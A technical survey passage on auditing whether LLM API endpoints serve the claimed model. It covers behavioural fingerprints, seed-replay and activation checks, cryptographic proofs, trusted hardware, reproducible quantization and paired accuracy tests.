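Most models give the same answers about common facts, and a single model often gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, which *KBF* introduced in May 2026, identifies a model using questions between these extremes, which that model answers the same way every time but other models answer differently. The answers don't have to be correct, since a mistake that a model reliably repeats is just as useful.

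In an experiment with four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. On questions about common facts, the other models gave the same answers 78% to 96% of the time, which makes the models hard to tell apart. On questions about very obscure facts, the models repeated their own answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

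The method has four steps:

1. Ask the reference model to propose specialist facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy.
2. Turn each fact into a short question, ask the reference several times under different settings, and keep the questions whose answers all agree. Optionally, drop those that a small, cheap model answers the same way.
3. Ask the reference the remaining questions again and count the answers that differ from the recorded ones. From this count, calculate p₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on the reference's mismatch rate.
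4. Ask the endpoint the same questions and count its mismatches, k, among n valid answers. Flag it if Pr(X ≥ k) is below 5%, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. GPT-5.4's recorded answer is 126 °C, and any answer within 3 degrees counts as a match.

Suppose the reference gives 4 mismatches on 200 questions, a rate of 2%. The upper bound p₀ is then 5.7%, and the tester flags the endpoint at 18 or more mismatches (9%). Because of this margin, the endpoint would still almost always pass if a system prompt doubled the correct model's mismatch rate to 4%. A substitute with a mismatch rate of 15% would fail more than 99% of the time, but one with a rate of 8% would fail only about a third of the time. The calculation treats the questions as independent, although the system sends them in groups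 of ten and one bad response could affect a whole group.

The KBF team tested 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, using each as the reference in turn. It counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a lower one. The method flagged all 155 of these substitutions and none of the 16 controls, in which the endpoint served the claimed model.

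These controls kept the provider, prompt and settings the same, so they measured only the variation between runs. There were also only 16 trials, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The team added 28 controls in September 2026, again without a false alarm, and tested other changes separately.

| Change to an otherwise honest endpoint | Tests | False alarms |
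|---|---|---|
| Role prompts, temperatures up to 0.7 and retrieved text, on five models | 30 | 0 |
| Five agent configurations, on 16 models | 80 | 2 |
| Deliberately difficult prompts and settings, on three models | 15 | 2 |
| Providers using 8-bit or 4-bit weights, for two models | 9 | 0 |
| Five provider routes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 0 |

Both false alarms in the second row came from GLM-4.7-Flash, whose answers didn't match its recorded ones 16% of the time even without any change. In the third row, one false alarm came from a system prompt that asked for approximate answers, which raised Kimi K2's mismatch rate to 20%, and the other came from GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1.

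In the first row's setups, KBF also caught all 60 substitutions. The kernel test did too, but it also flagged the unchanged model in 29 of 30 trials. This is not a fault, since equality tests are meant to detect such changes.

The same answers can serve both purposes, as the results for the nine lower-precision endpoints show. None exceeded KBF's limit on total mismatches. But when the team compared the answers question by question with the reference's earlier ones, using McNemar's test for paired data, it could distinguish four of the nine from the reference.

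KBF is less reliable at detecting a substitution when the replacement is more expensive than the reference. It missed 13 of 85 such substitutions, ten of them with GPT-4.1-nano as the reference. A stronger model also gets right many of the facts that a weaker one does, so it produces fewer mismatches. This matters little to a customer worried about being given a cheaper model, but it means that a pass does not establish which model is deployed.

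The recorded answers also go out of date. All 16 models remained stable for seven weeks. After nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and after six months, GLM-5's had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A tester should therefore repeat step 3 on the day of an audit. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

### Fingerprints from random answers

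Other fingerprints use the biases in models' "random" choices. IRIS, the test from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that also estimates the substituted fraction, uses random strings. The paper checks how specific IRIS is by changing one thing about an endpoint and testing 80 responses at the 1% level.

| Change at the endpoint | Share of tests that flagged it |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Adjacent temperature | 8% |
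| Much higher temperature (1.5 or 2.0) | 30% |
| Temperature 0 | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, minimal or high | 61% |
| Different base model | 78% |

A different base model is almost ten times as likely to cause a flag as a small change in temperature, but only 1.3 times as likely as a change in reasoning effort. A flag alone therefore can't distinguish a different base model from a change in reasoning effort. The developers argue that a customer can see a change in effort from the token counts on the bill, so a tester should check those first. The figure for different base models comes from only three models, so it may not hold for others.

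IRIS is also sensitive to precision. When a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 replaced the 16-bit version, IRIS classed as unusual 35% of the responses from the 0.6-billion-parameter model and all of those from the 4-billion-parameter model. Its classifier perfectly separated two providers of Mistral Nemo, even though both advertised 8-bit weights. In the KBF team's test of five routes to Claude Sonnet 4.6, IRIS wrongly flagged the one through Amazon Bedrock.

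*One Token Is Enough* uses ten requests for a one-word answer, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favorite color, in each of four languages. The tester sends each request 15 to 30 times at temperature 1 and records how often each answer occurs. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53, while Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times.

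The distance between two sets of answers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the requests:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

Here M is the average of the distributions P and Q, and H is the entropy in bits. If one model answers "heads" 50% of the time and another 70%, the divergence is 0.03. If one always answers 42 and the other always 47, the divergence is 1.

With all 40 requests and 165 models, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight requests, or about 120 calls, the rate was 10.6%. But the true claims compared one half of a model's responses with the other half, so they hardly tested how changing providers affects the results. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

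The paper found that 10 of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. It overstates this result by describing the 10 pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 on Azure and on OpenAI's own service, for example, had a distance of 0.39, which is below the median for different models. Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail had a distance of 0.72, which is a much stronger reason to investigate.

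Single-token fingerprints need only text and a trusted endpoint for the reference, but the caller must be able to set the temperature and turn off reasoning. The paper excluded models that always reason before they answer, which include some of the newer models that customers most want to check.

### The output layer's signature

If an endpoint returns enough log probabilities, the tester can look for a pattern that comes from the weights themselves. The last step of the network multiplies a vector h of d internal numbers by a fixed matrix W to produce the logits:

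z = Wh

In a tiny model with three tokens and d = 1, W might be (2, 1, 0), so the logits are always 2h, h and 0. If h is 1, the log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If h is 0.5, they are −0.68, −1.18 and −1.68. The middle value is always halfway between the other two, whatever the prompt. If W were (3, 1, 0), the middle value would always be a third of the way from the lowest to the highest.

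In a real model, d is usually a few thousand and the vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens, so the possible logits fill only a d-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. Converting them to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit, which adds at most one dimension. Prompts and system prompts change h but not W, and temperature only rescales the logits, so none of them affects the signature. Penalties and truncation can change it if the API applies them before reporting the probabilities.

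To check the pattern against a known W, the tester needs log probabilities for more than d + 1 tokens at the same position. APIs usually return at most 20, and almost any set of 20 values would fit the pattern. *KBF* notes that fingerprints of this kind, including those that Yang and Wu described in 2024 and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta described in 2025, need an API that returns probabilities, which resellers rarely pass on.

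### Close relatives and fine-tuned copies

A short period of fine-tuning may change a model's weights so little that a fingerprint that tolerates 4-bit or 8-bit rounding errors also tolerates the change. Fine-tuning a model on customer-service conversations, for example, would probably not change most of its answers about boiling points. If the training also leaves the output layer unchanged, as LoRA training often does, the copy has the same output-layer signature. An equality test may still reject, but a new system prompt would also produce a rejection with a matching fingerprint.

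Longer training can make a model look unrelated to its own base. *One Token Is Enough* placed Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, which derives from Llama 3.3, closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. But it correctly placed Cogito v2.1 671B, which started from a DeepSeek model, nearest to the DeepSeek models. Overall, a model's nearest neighbor belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

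The same study found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a distance of 0.14 from Qwen3-235B, the same as the median distance between two samples of a single model. Palmyra X5 could be a lightly modified Qwen model, or the endpoint could have been serving Qwen itself. The fingerprint can't distinguish these possibilities, and the paper makes no claim about intent.

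Models that a developer trains separately can also be similar, because they may share training data and methods. KBF caught all 12 economically relevant substitutions within a family, but it only narrowly distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.6. It missed only this pair when it used a fixed margin of 7 percentage points above the reference's own mismatch rate instead of its usual rule.

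A tester who suspects that the endpoint is running a particular relative of the claimed model can use that relative as the comparison model in step 2 of KBF, to keep only questions on which the two models disagree. If too few questions remain, the test will have little power to tell the models apart. She should then fingerprint both models with the same settings and see which fingerprint is closer to the endpoint's.

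### Evidence from resellers and gateways

*Real Money, Fake Models* examines unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. These services offer access to models in regions where the developers restrict it, and they don't document where that access comes from. The researchers searched the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences for addresses that replaced an official API's, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

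The study audited three of these services in depth, testing eight models from each. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends eight fixed questions and finds the nearest match in a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the nearest match was not the claimed model. For another three, the nearest match was the claimed model, but its distance was more than 25% greater than for the official endpoint.

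Of the 11 mismatched endpoints, four matched another developer's model, such as GLM-4-9B for an endpoint sold as GPT-5. The other seven matched a different model from the same developer. Two of those matched a larger model than the one advertised, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, so saving money is an unlikely motive. Two more matched DeepSeek-Chat instead of DeepSeek-Reasoner. The study describes these as the non-thinking and thinking modes, so a changed reasoning setting could explain that result.

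The number of mismatches that honest resellers would have produced is uncertain. On six endpoints that the researchers controlled, LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3%, so 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch. But when the KBF team ran LLMmap with its own library, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest controls, or 31%. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce 11 or more mismatches about one time in ten.

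The best evidence comes from two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints, which fall into the last cell of the two-by-two table. The kernel test rejected both on the two benchmarks it used, and GLM-4-9B was the nearest model in the library to each. Their distances from GLM-4-9B were 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own library entry, so GLM-4-9B was not a close match. The results support the claim that the resellers did not provide the official GPT-5 service, but only weakly support the claim that they served GLM.

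An endpoint can match a model's fingerprint and still give much less accurate answers. The largest loss of accuracy in the study occurred where the fingerprint matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through the official API but about 37% through each of three resellers, although LLMmap identified the model at all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study could not establish the cause.

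The KBF team's own audit flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resellers' platforms, and six of the seven flagged endpoints were sold as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, with mismatch rates of 8% and 9%, which a change in settings or an outdated reference could explain. On another platform, the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were 48% and 44%, far above the 20% that the prompt for approximate answers produced in Kimi K2, which makes a different model much more likely. Among seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

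*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference 2026) presents GateScope, a tool that checks response content, multi-turn conversations, billing and response times through the public API. It identifies models with a classifier trained on their answers to 55 test questions, and reports the share of responses that the classifier attributes to the advertised model. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the study recorded silent downgrades, model switches and billing discrepancies on live gateways.

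Several independent signs of a problem make a stronger case than one, but billing errors and slow responses can occur with the correct model. Lin and colleagues also give no limit on how often an honest endpoint would score badly on the share of attributed responses. They say they look for observable inconsistencies and do not try to infer what happens inside a gateway. Their method can identify gateways to investigate further, but confirming a substitution would take more evidence, such as the provider's routing logs.

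## Stronger checks when the provider cooperates

Even hundreds of sampled responses may not reveal an 8-bit copy of the model. A provider can make testing far more sensitive by sharing the random seed behind each response, sending some of the model's internal numbers, or running the model on hardware that certifies what it has loaded. Most of these checks require the tester to have the model's weights, so an outside customer can't use them on a closed model. The developer can still use them to check its own service, as Karvonen and colleagues point out.

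### Replaying the random draws

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced Token-DiFR, which compares each returned token with the one the reference model would have drawn from the same random numbers. It relies on the Gumbel-Max trick, a way of sampling that vLLM and most other modern backends use. For every token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a number u_i between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise:

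g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

It then returns the token with the highest value of

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T the temperature.

This gives the right probabilities because choosing the token with the highest z is equivalent to choosing the token whose alarm clock rings first. Token i's clock rings at time t_i = −ln(u_i) / e^(ℓ_i/T), and z_i = −T ln(t_i), so the earliest ringing time gives the highest z. The ringing times follow exponential distributions with rates e^(ℓ_i/T). The chance that token i's clock rings first is its share of the total rate, e^(ℓ_i/T) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j/T), which is the softmax formula.

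The seed fixes every u_i and therefore all the noise. If the provider and the tester use the same seed and sampling code, their values of z can differ only because their logits differ. The tester computes z on the reference and scores the returned token by how far it falls short of the winner:

δ = max_i z_i − z_returned

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces these numbers:

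| Token | Logit | u | Noise | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.84 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The reference draws B. If the endpoint also returned B, the score is 0. If it returned A, the score is 0.03, which a change of GPU could easily cause. If it returned C, the score is 1.48, far more than rounding normally produces. Without the seed, C would look unremarkable, since the model picks it 9% of the time.

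The tester caps very large scores, averages them over many tokens, and flags the endpoint if the average is higher than honest runs would produce. She feeds the prompt and the whole response to the reference in one pass, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them would. The reference predicts each token from the endpoint's own preceding tokens, so one different token does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

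### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each model, they generated responses of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts in nine configurations. The reference ran in 16-bit precision with vLLM on one H200 GPU. Four variants that an honest provider might use ran on an A100 GPU, on four H200s, on four A100s, or with Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM. The other four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1, or the wrong seed.

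In some honest setups, the match rate was below the paper's summary figure of over 98% of tokens. About 99% matched in all honest runs of the two 8-billion-parameter models, but the rate for the mixture-of-experts model ranged from 95% to almost 100%. The 4-bit copies matched on 92% to 93% of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because at many positions one token is almost certain. Most tokens therefore give little evidence of whether the provider has changed anything, so the tester needs a large batch.

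Serious faults such as 4-bit weights took roughly 100 to 500 tokens to detect, and an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000. The table shows results for the mixture-of-experts model, the hardest of the three. It gives the AUC for false-alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
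| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.98 corresponds to an average power of about 95% at these low false-alarm rates. The paper's main result for 300 tokens, an AUC above 0.999, covers all false-alarm rates. Each batch contained tokens drawn at random from many responses. Three hundred consecutive tokens from a single response may be less informative, because disagreements tend to cluster.

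Because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the test never detected the higher temperature. Among tokens that pass the reference's top-k and top-p filters, the average score was 0.02 for the honest run on one A100 and less than 0.005 for the run at temperature 1.1. When the tester used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

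Hugging Face's library caused a larger problem. An honest run of the mixture-of-experts model with this library averaged 0.06 by the same measure, slightly more than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left this run out of the main comparison because they considered the difference unacceptably large. A tester who accepts this library must allow higher scores, which would make real faults harder to detect.

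Average surprisal, which needs no seed, also detected the change in temperature. But it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization, and a provider can manipulate it. When the researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama until its average surprisal matched the reference's, a surprisal test did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because lowering the temperature does not make it choose the tokens that the reference would choose with the same seed.

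Averages can also hide rare faults. In one simulated bug, the software picked 1% of tokens by choosing at random between the two most likely candidates. The usual average missed this on the mixture-of-experts model, but a score that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A tester can calculate several such scores from one replay, as long as she corrects for multiple tests.

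To use Token-DiFR on ordinary traffic, the tester needs both the seed and the provider's exact sampling code. vLLM's code is public, but providers may use their own instead. If the provider uses speculative decoding, it would also have to record how it accepted or replaced each drafted token. Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to check such records but have not tested it.

### Greedy requests need no shared seed

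At temperature 0 the noise term disappears, and the score becomes the gap between the reference's highest logit and the logit of the returned token. A tester who has the reference weights can calculate this without the provider's help for any endpoint that applies the temperature setting. Honest endpoints often fail an exact comparison of greedy responses, but this score increases by almost nothing when the returned token's logit is nearly tied with the highest.

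Karvonen and colleagues tried this in November 2025 on five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens. For comparison, they scored their own copies with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow's was close to that of the copy with 8-bit weights, the precision SiliconFlow advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, though the scores don't measure quality. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The study did not replay their responses with that template, which would show how much of the difference remains.

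A dishonest provider could also send only temperature-0 requests to the genuine model, so a good result at temperature 0 does not show that the same model handles a customer's ordinary traffic.

### Comparing internal activations

A test based on tokens can't distinguish two models when they return the same token. Their activations, the numbers each network computes internally, usually still differ slightly. A provider could send these numbers along with the text, but that would be a lot of data, because one token's activations in one layer of a modern model contain 4,096 numbers or more.

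Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compresses the activations. The provider and the tester use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has only a few rows, and the provider sends f = Pa, where a is the list of activations. The tester runs the reference over the returned text, calculates f̂ = Pâ from her own activations â, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. The seed isn't used for sampling, so the provider doesn't have to reveal how it draws tokens.

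Suppose the provider's activations are (1.00, 2.00, −1.00, 0.50), the tester's are (1.02, 1.97, −1.01, 0.50), and P has the single row (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Then f is −0.75 and f̂ is −0.73, so the distance between them is 0.02. Multiplying by √(4/1) to correct for the compression from four numbers to one gives 0.04, close to the true distance of 0.037. A single row can give a misleading estimate, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that enough random rows approximately preserve distances.

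On the mixture-of-experts model, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and an 8-bit cache from 16 tokens. At false-alarm rates below 1%, it had almost no power to detect a wrong seed or temperature, because the seed and temperature affect only the final step, when the token is drawn.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes them as a polynomial. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its original rule uses one threshold for all models and fails to detect quantization. They trained a new classifier on TOPLOC's measurements and compared how much data each method needed to detect an 8-bit cache from 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B with matching GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token to reach a restricted AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 0.63. These figures are below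 one byte because the provider sends a fingerprint for only some tokens. For the mixture-of-experts model, with an A100 at the provider and an H200 at the tester, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

Neither method shows that the genuine model generated the text. A provider could generate a response with a cheaper model, run the genuine model over it, and send the resulting activations. These activations would match the tester's perfectly, because she runs the same model over the same text. The fingerprint proves only that the genuine model processed the text, which Karvonen and colleagues call reconstructability.

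This trick would probably save the provider money, judging by the researchers' own figure for the speed of such a pass, although they argue that it saves nothing because the provider still has to run the genuine model. If reading a response costs a third to a fifth as much as generating it, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the genuine one, the provider would spend only 30% to 43% of what it costs to generate the response with the genuine model. Checking the tokens against a shared seed closes this loophole, and the researchers recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

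### Cryptographic proofs

All of these methods require the tester to rerun the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, she can instead check a short certificate that the output follows from the input and a fixed set of weights, without seeing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to those weights. If the developer of a closed model published a commitment, a customer could check that a reseller used the same weights. The proof covers only the calculations its designers included, so the random draw that selects each token must be proved too.

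Generating these proofs has been slow. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token response one token at a time would take more than 18 days. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces complete proofs with faster spot checks. The provider commits to the numbers passing between the model's layers before learning which ones the tester will check. The tester then picks some layers and entries, and the provider reveals those numbers with proofs that they belong to the commitment. The tester recalculates them from the public weights and accepts small rounding errors.

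For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 response that took 10.2 seconds to generate, the method added 99 milliseconds of work for the provider and 12 milliseconds for the tester, who needs no GPU. The provider's extra work was also below 1% on three newer models. But someone must first generate the system's public parameters and keep the numbers used to generate them secret.

The tester can also miss errors in parts she doesn't check. Suppose she has a 25% chance of selecting a faulty layer, 5% of that layer's entries are wrong, and she checks 20 entries at random. Her chance of finding the fault is 0.25 × (1 − 0.95^20), or 16%. If she selects the layer and entries independently for each of 20 responses, her chance rises to 97%.

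Baser and colleagues report that the method detected 96% of attacks in their own comparison, against 83% for TOPLOC and 100% for zkLLM. They also report 0% for raw last-layer activations, although they describe that method as a high-accuracy upper bound. The paper's detection figures therefore need independent confirmation.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids most of these calculations. The processor hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hashes with a key that the tester can trace to the manufacturer. She compares them with the hashes of the published weights and of serving software that she or others have inspected. If that software also fixes the decoding settings, the signed hashes cover those too.

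In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed inference by running Llama 3 8B with vLLM on one H100 GPU. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second, 2.9% fewer than the 971 produced without protection. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64. A busy provider would therefore lose little capacity, though these figures come from a small model on a single GPU.

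The tester has to trust the manufacturer's design and keys, the software that the processor measured, and whoever published the expected hashes. She also needs to know that the response she received came from the attested machine, for example because her encrypted connection ends inside it. Otherwise, a provider could attest one machine and answer from another. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle, since providers need suitable hardware and must choose to offer attestations.

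### Hashes of quantized files

If the attested hash matches the hash of the developer's original file, the tester knows that the machine loaded those weights. A quantized copy has a different hash. A signature on that copy proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer made it faithfully from the original weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes.

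*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use for quantized models. None recorded everything needed to rebuild the files exactly. Even where the original weights were available, the repositories did not record the compiler, the processor type and the settings used to build the quantization software.

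These details matter because they affect rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. Many processors can do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Only some compilers use the combined operation by default. Quantization software tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error, so a small rounding difference can change which scale it keeps, and therefore the stored weights.

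Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories, using the information and data the publisher had disclosed. Only one of the eight files came out identical. After they added two missing settings, the precision of each group of weights and whether the compiler combined operations, seven files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor and five on an ARM processor.

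They also needed the publisher's calibration statistics, which the software uses to identify the weights that matter most. When they recalculated the statistics for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new ones changed 141 of the 335 tensors (blocks of numbers) in the quantized file.

An honest rebuild can therefore fail a hash check. The tester could instead measure how much the weights differ. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing only the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, typically by about 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a 4-bit weight to the next available value typically changed it by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much.

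The test could detect random tampering of this kind once it affected about 0.02% of the weights, provided the tester knew which two build environments to compare. If she had to allow for any of the five pairs of environments on which Liu and Tsai calibrated their test, the threshold rose to about 0.2%, so roughly two million weights could be altered without detection. Carefully chosen edits can do harm well below this threshold. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the numbers that represent one word, and none of their statistics detected the change.

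Exact rebuilding is therefore much safer, and publishers could make it easier. When Liu and Tsai prevented the compiler from combining operations, ARM and x86 machines produced identical files in all four formats they tested. They evaluated quality in one of those formats and found no measurable loss. If publishers also disclosed their settings and calibration statistics, anyone could rebuild a file and compare hashes.

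Rebuilding only a random part of the file saves work but easily misses small changes. If someone had altered 100 of 4.3 million blocks, a tester would have to rebuild about 127,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one altered block. Even a complete rebuild won't detect original weights that someone has designed to misbehave only after quantization, because the rebuild reproduces the harmful file exactly.

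### Choosing a method

For an open-weight model, the greedy test is the natural first step because it requires nothing from the provider. If the provider shares its seeds, the tester can also check ordinary sampled responses. For assurance about every request, attested hardware is more practical than a full cryptographic proof, provided the tester trusts the hardware manufacturer.

| Method | Access | Cost | What a pass supports | Tolerance of harmless noise |
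|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed, sampling code and weights | One replay; about 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000 to 5,000 for an 8-bit cache | The reference would have drawn nearly the same tokens | Good for hardware and software included in the calibration |
| Greedy Token-DiFR | Text at temperature 0 and weights | One replay; about 500,000 tokens per endpoint in the case study | Greedy responses fit the reference | Good for near ties; a different template can raise the score |
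| Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC | Activations and weights | One replay; to reach 0.999 on an 8-bit cache, under 1 byte per token with matching GPUs, but 7.25 (Activation-DiFR) or 32 (TOPLOC) with different GPUs | The reference model processed the text | Good, but mixed hardware requires more data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof and a commitment to the weights | Minutes of proving per forward pass in 2024 and 2025 | The committed weights produced the calculated output | The proof checks fixed arithmetic, so there is no noise to allow for |
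| TensorCommitments | Commitments, proofs and weights | About 1% more work for the provider; 12 ms for the tester | The checked parts of the calculation are correct | Accepts errors below a chosen limit |
| Trusted hardware | Attestation and expected hashes | Throughput loss of 3% to 15% in one 2025 test | The machine loaded the stated software and weights | Unaffected, since it does not compare outputs |
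| Signed file hash | File, signature and expected hash | Very low | The signer's identity and an unchanged file | None; an honest rebuild may have a different hash |

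## Measuring whether a difference harms quality

A test that rejects equality shows that users receive different text, but not that the text is worse. To find out whether it is worse, the tester has to score the responses, for example by running the code they contain or checking their answers against a key.

### Distance and accuracy

Gao and colleagues point out that the kernel test becomes a test of accuracy if the kernel depends only on whether each response is correct. The distance is then the squared difference in accuracy. If the reference solves 80% of the problems and the endpoint solves 70%, the distance is 0.1² = 0.01. Two models that write different text but solve the same number of problems have a distance of zero.

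The usual Hamming distance is only loosely related to accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of versions of the same models on the coding problems from their audit. Pairs with a larger distance tended to have a larger accuracy gap, but distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that gap (R² = 0.392).

Many of the exceptions were pairs in which both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems. For example, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B wrote plausible but incorrect code, while a 4-bit copy wrote nonsense with long runs of exclamation marks. Their accuracy was about equally poor, but their text had little in common. Conversely, if an endpoint copies the reference's correct solution to a mathematics problem except for the last digit of the answer, its answer is wrong even though the distance is tiny.

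The length of the task may matter too. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured seven hosted routes to DeepSeek models in two ways. The average measure sends fixed prompts many times and estimates how far the answer frequencies differ from the reference model's. For the extreme measure, the endpoint writes 500-token passages in 20 separate runs, and the test calculates how unlikely each passage is under the reference model. The runs that deviate most show whether the endpoint occasionally behaves very differently from the reference.

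Neither measure correlated much with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But on routes with large extreme deviations, pass rates on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, fell as the tasks required more model output. Wu and colleagues suggest that one bad stretch can ruin a long task. This is plausible, but seven routes are too few to establish it. They are also too few to rule out a link with GPQA-Diamond, since a correlation across seven points has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

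### Comparing scores item by item

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 benchmark items on the reference and the endpoint. The reference scores 80.0% and the endpoint 78.4%. If she treats these as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points and the 1.6-point gap has a p-value of about 0.38. She would conclude that chance could easily explain the gap.

But the two scores come from the same items, so they are not independent. The individual results might look like this:

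| | Endpoint right | Endpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 770 | 30 |
| **Reference wrong** | 14 | 186 |

The 956 items on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 44 would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. A split of 30 to 14 is unusual for a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar proposed this comparison in 1947, with the statistic

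(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / 44 = 5.82

where b counts the items that only the reference solves and c those that only the endpoint solves. The p-value is about 0.016.

Kübler and colleagues adapted McNemar's test to detect degraded models. They calculate the exact probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.011 here. This is lower than McNemar's p-value partly because their test detects only a loss of accuracy. A tester who also wants to detect a substitute that scores higher than the reference needs the two-sided version.

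This test tolerates numerical noise better than an exact comparison of outputs. Rounding errors turn some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. As long as neither direction is more common, the noise adds to b and c equally and doesn't cause extra false alarms. It does reduce power. If f is the share of items on which the models disagree and δ is the true drop in accuracy, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level is roughly

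N = 6.2 × f / δ²

Detecting a one-point drop takes about 3,100 items if the models disagree on 5% of them, and 6,200 if they disagree on 10%.

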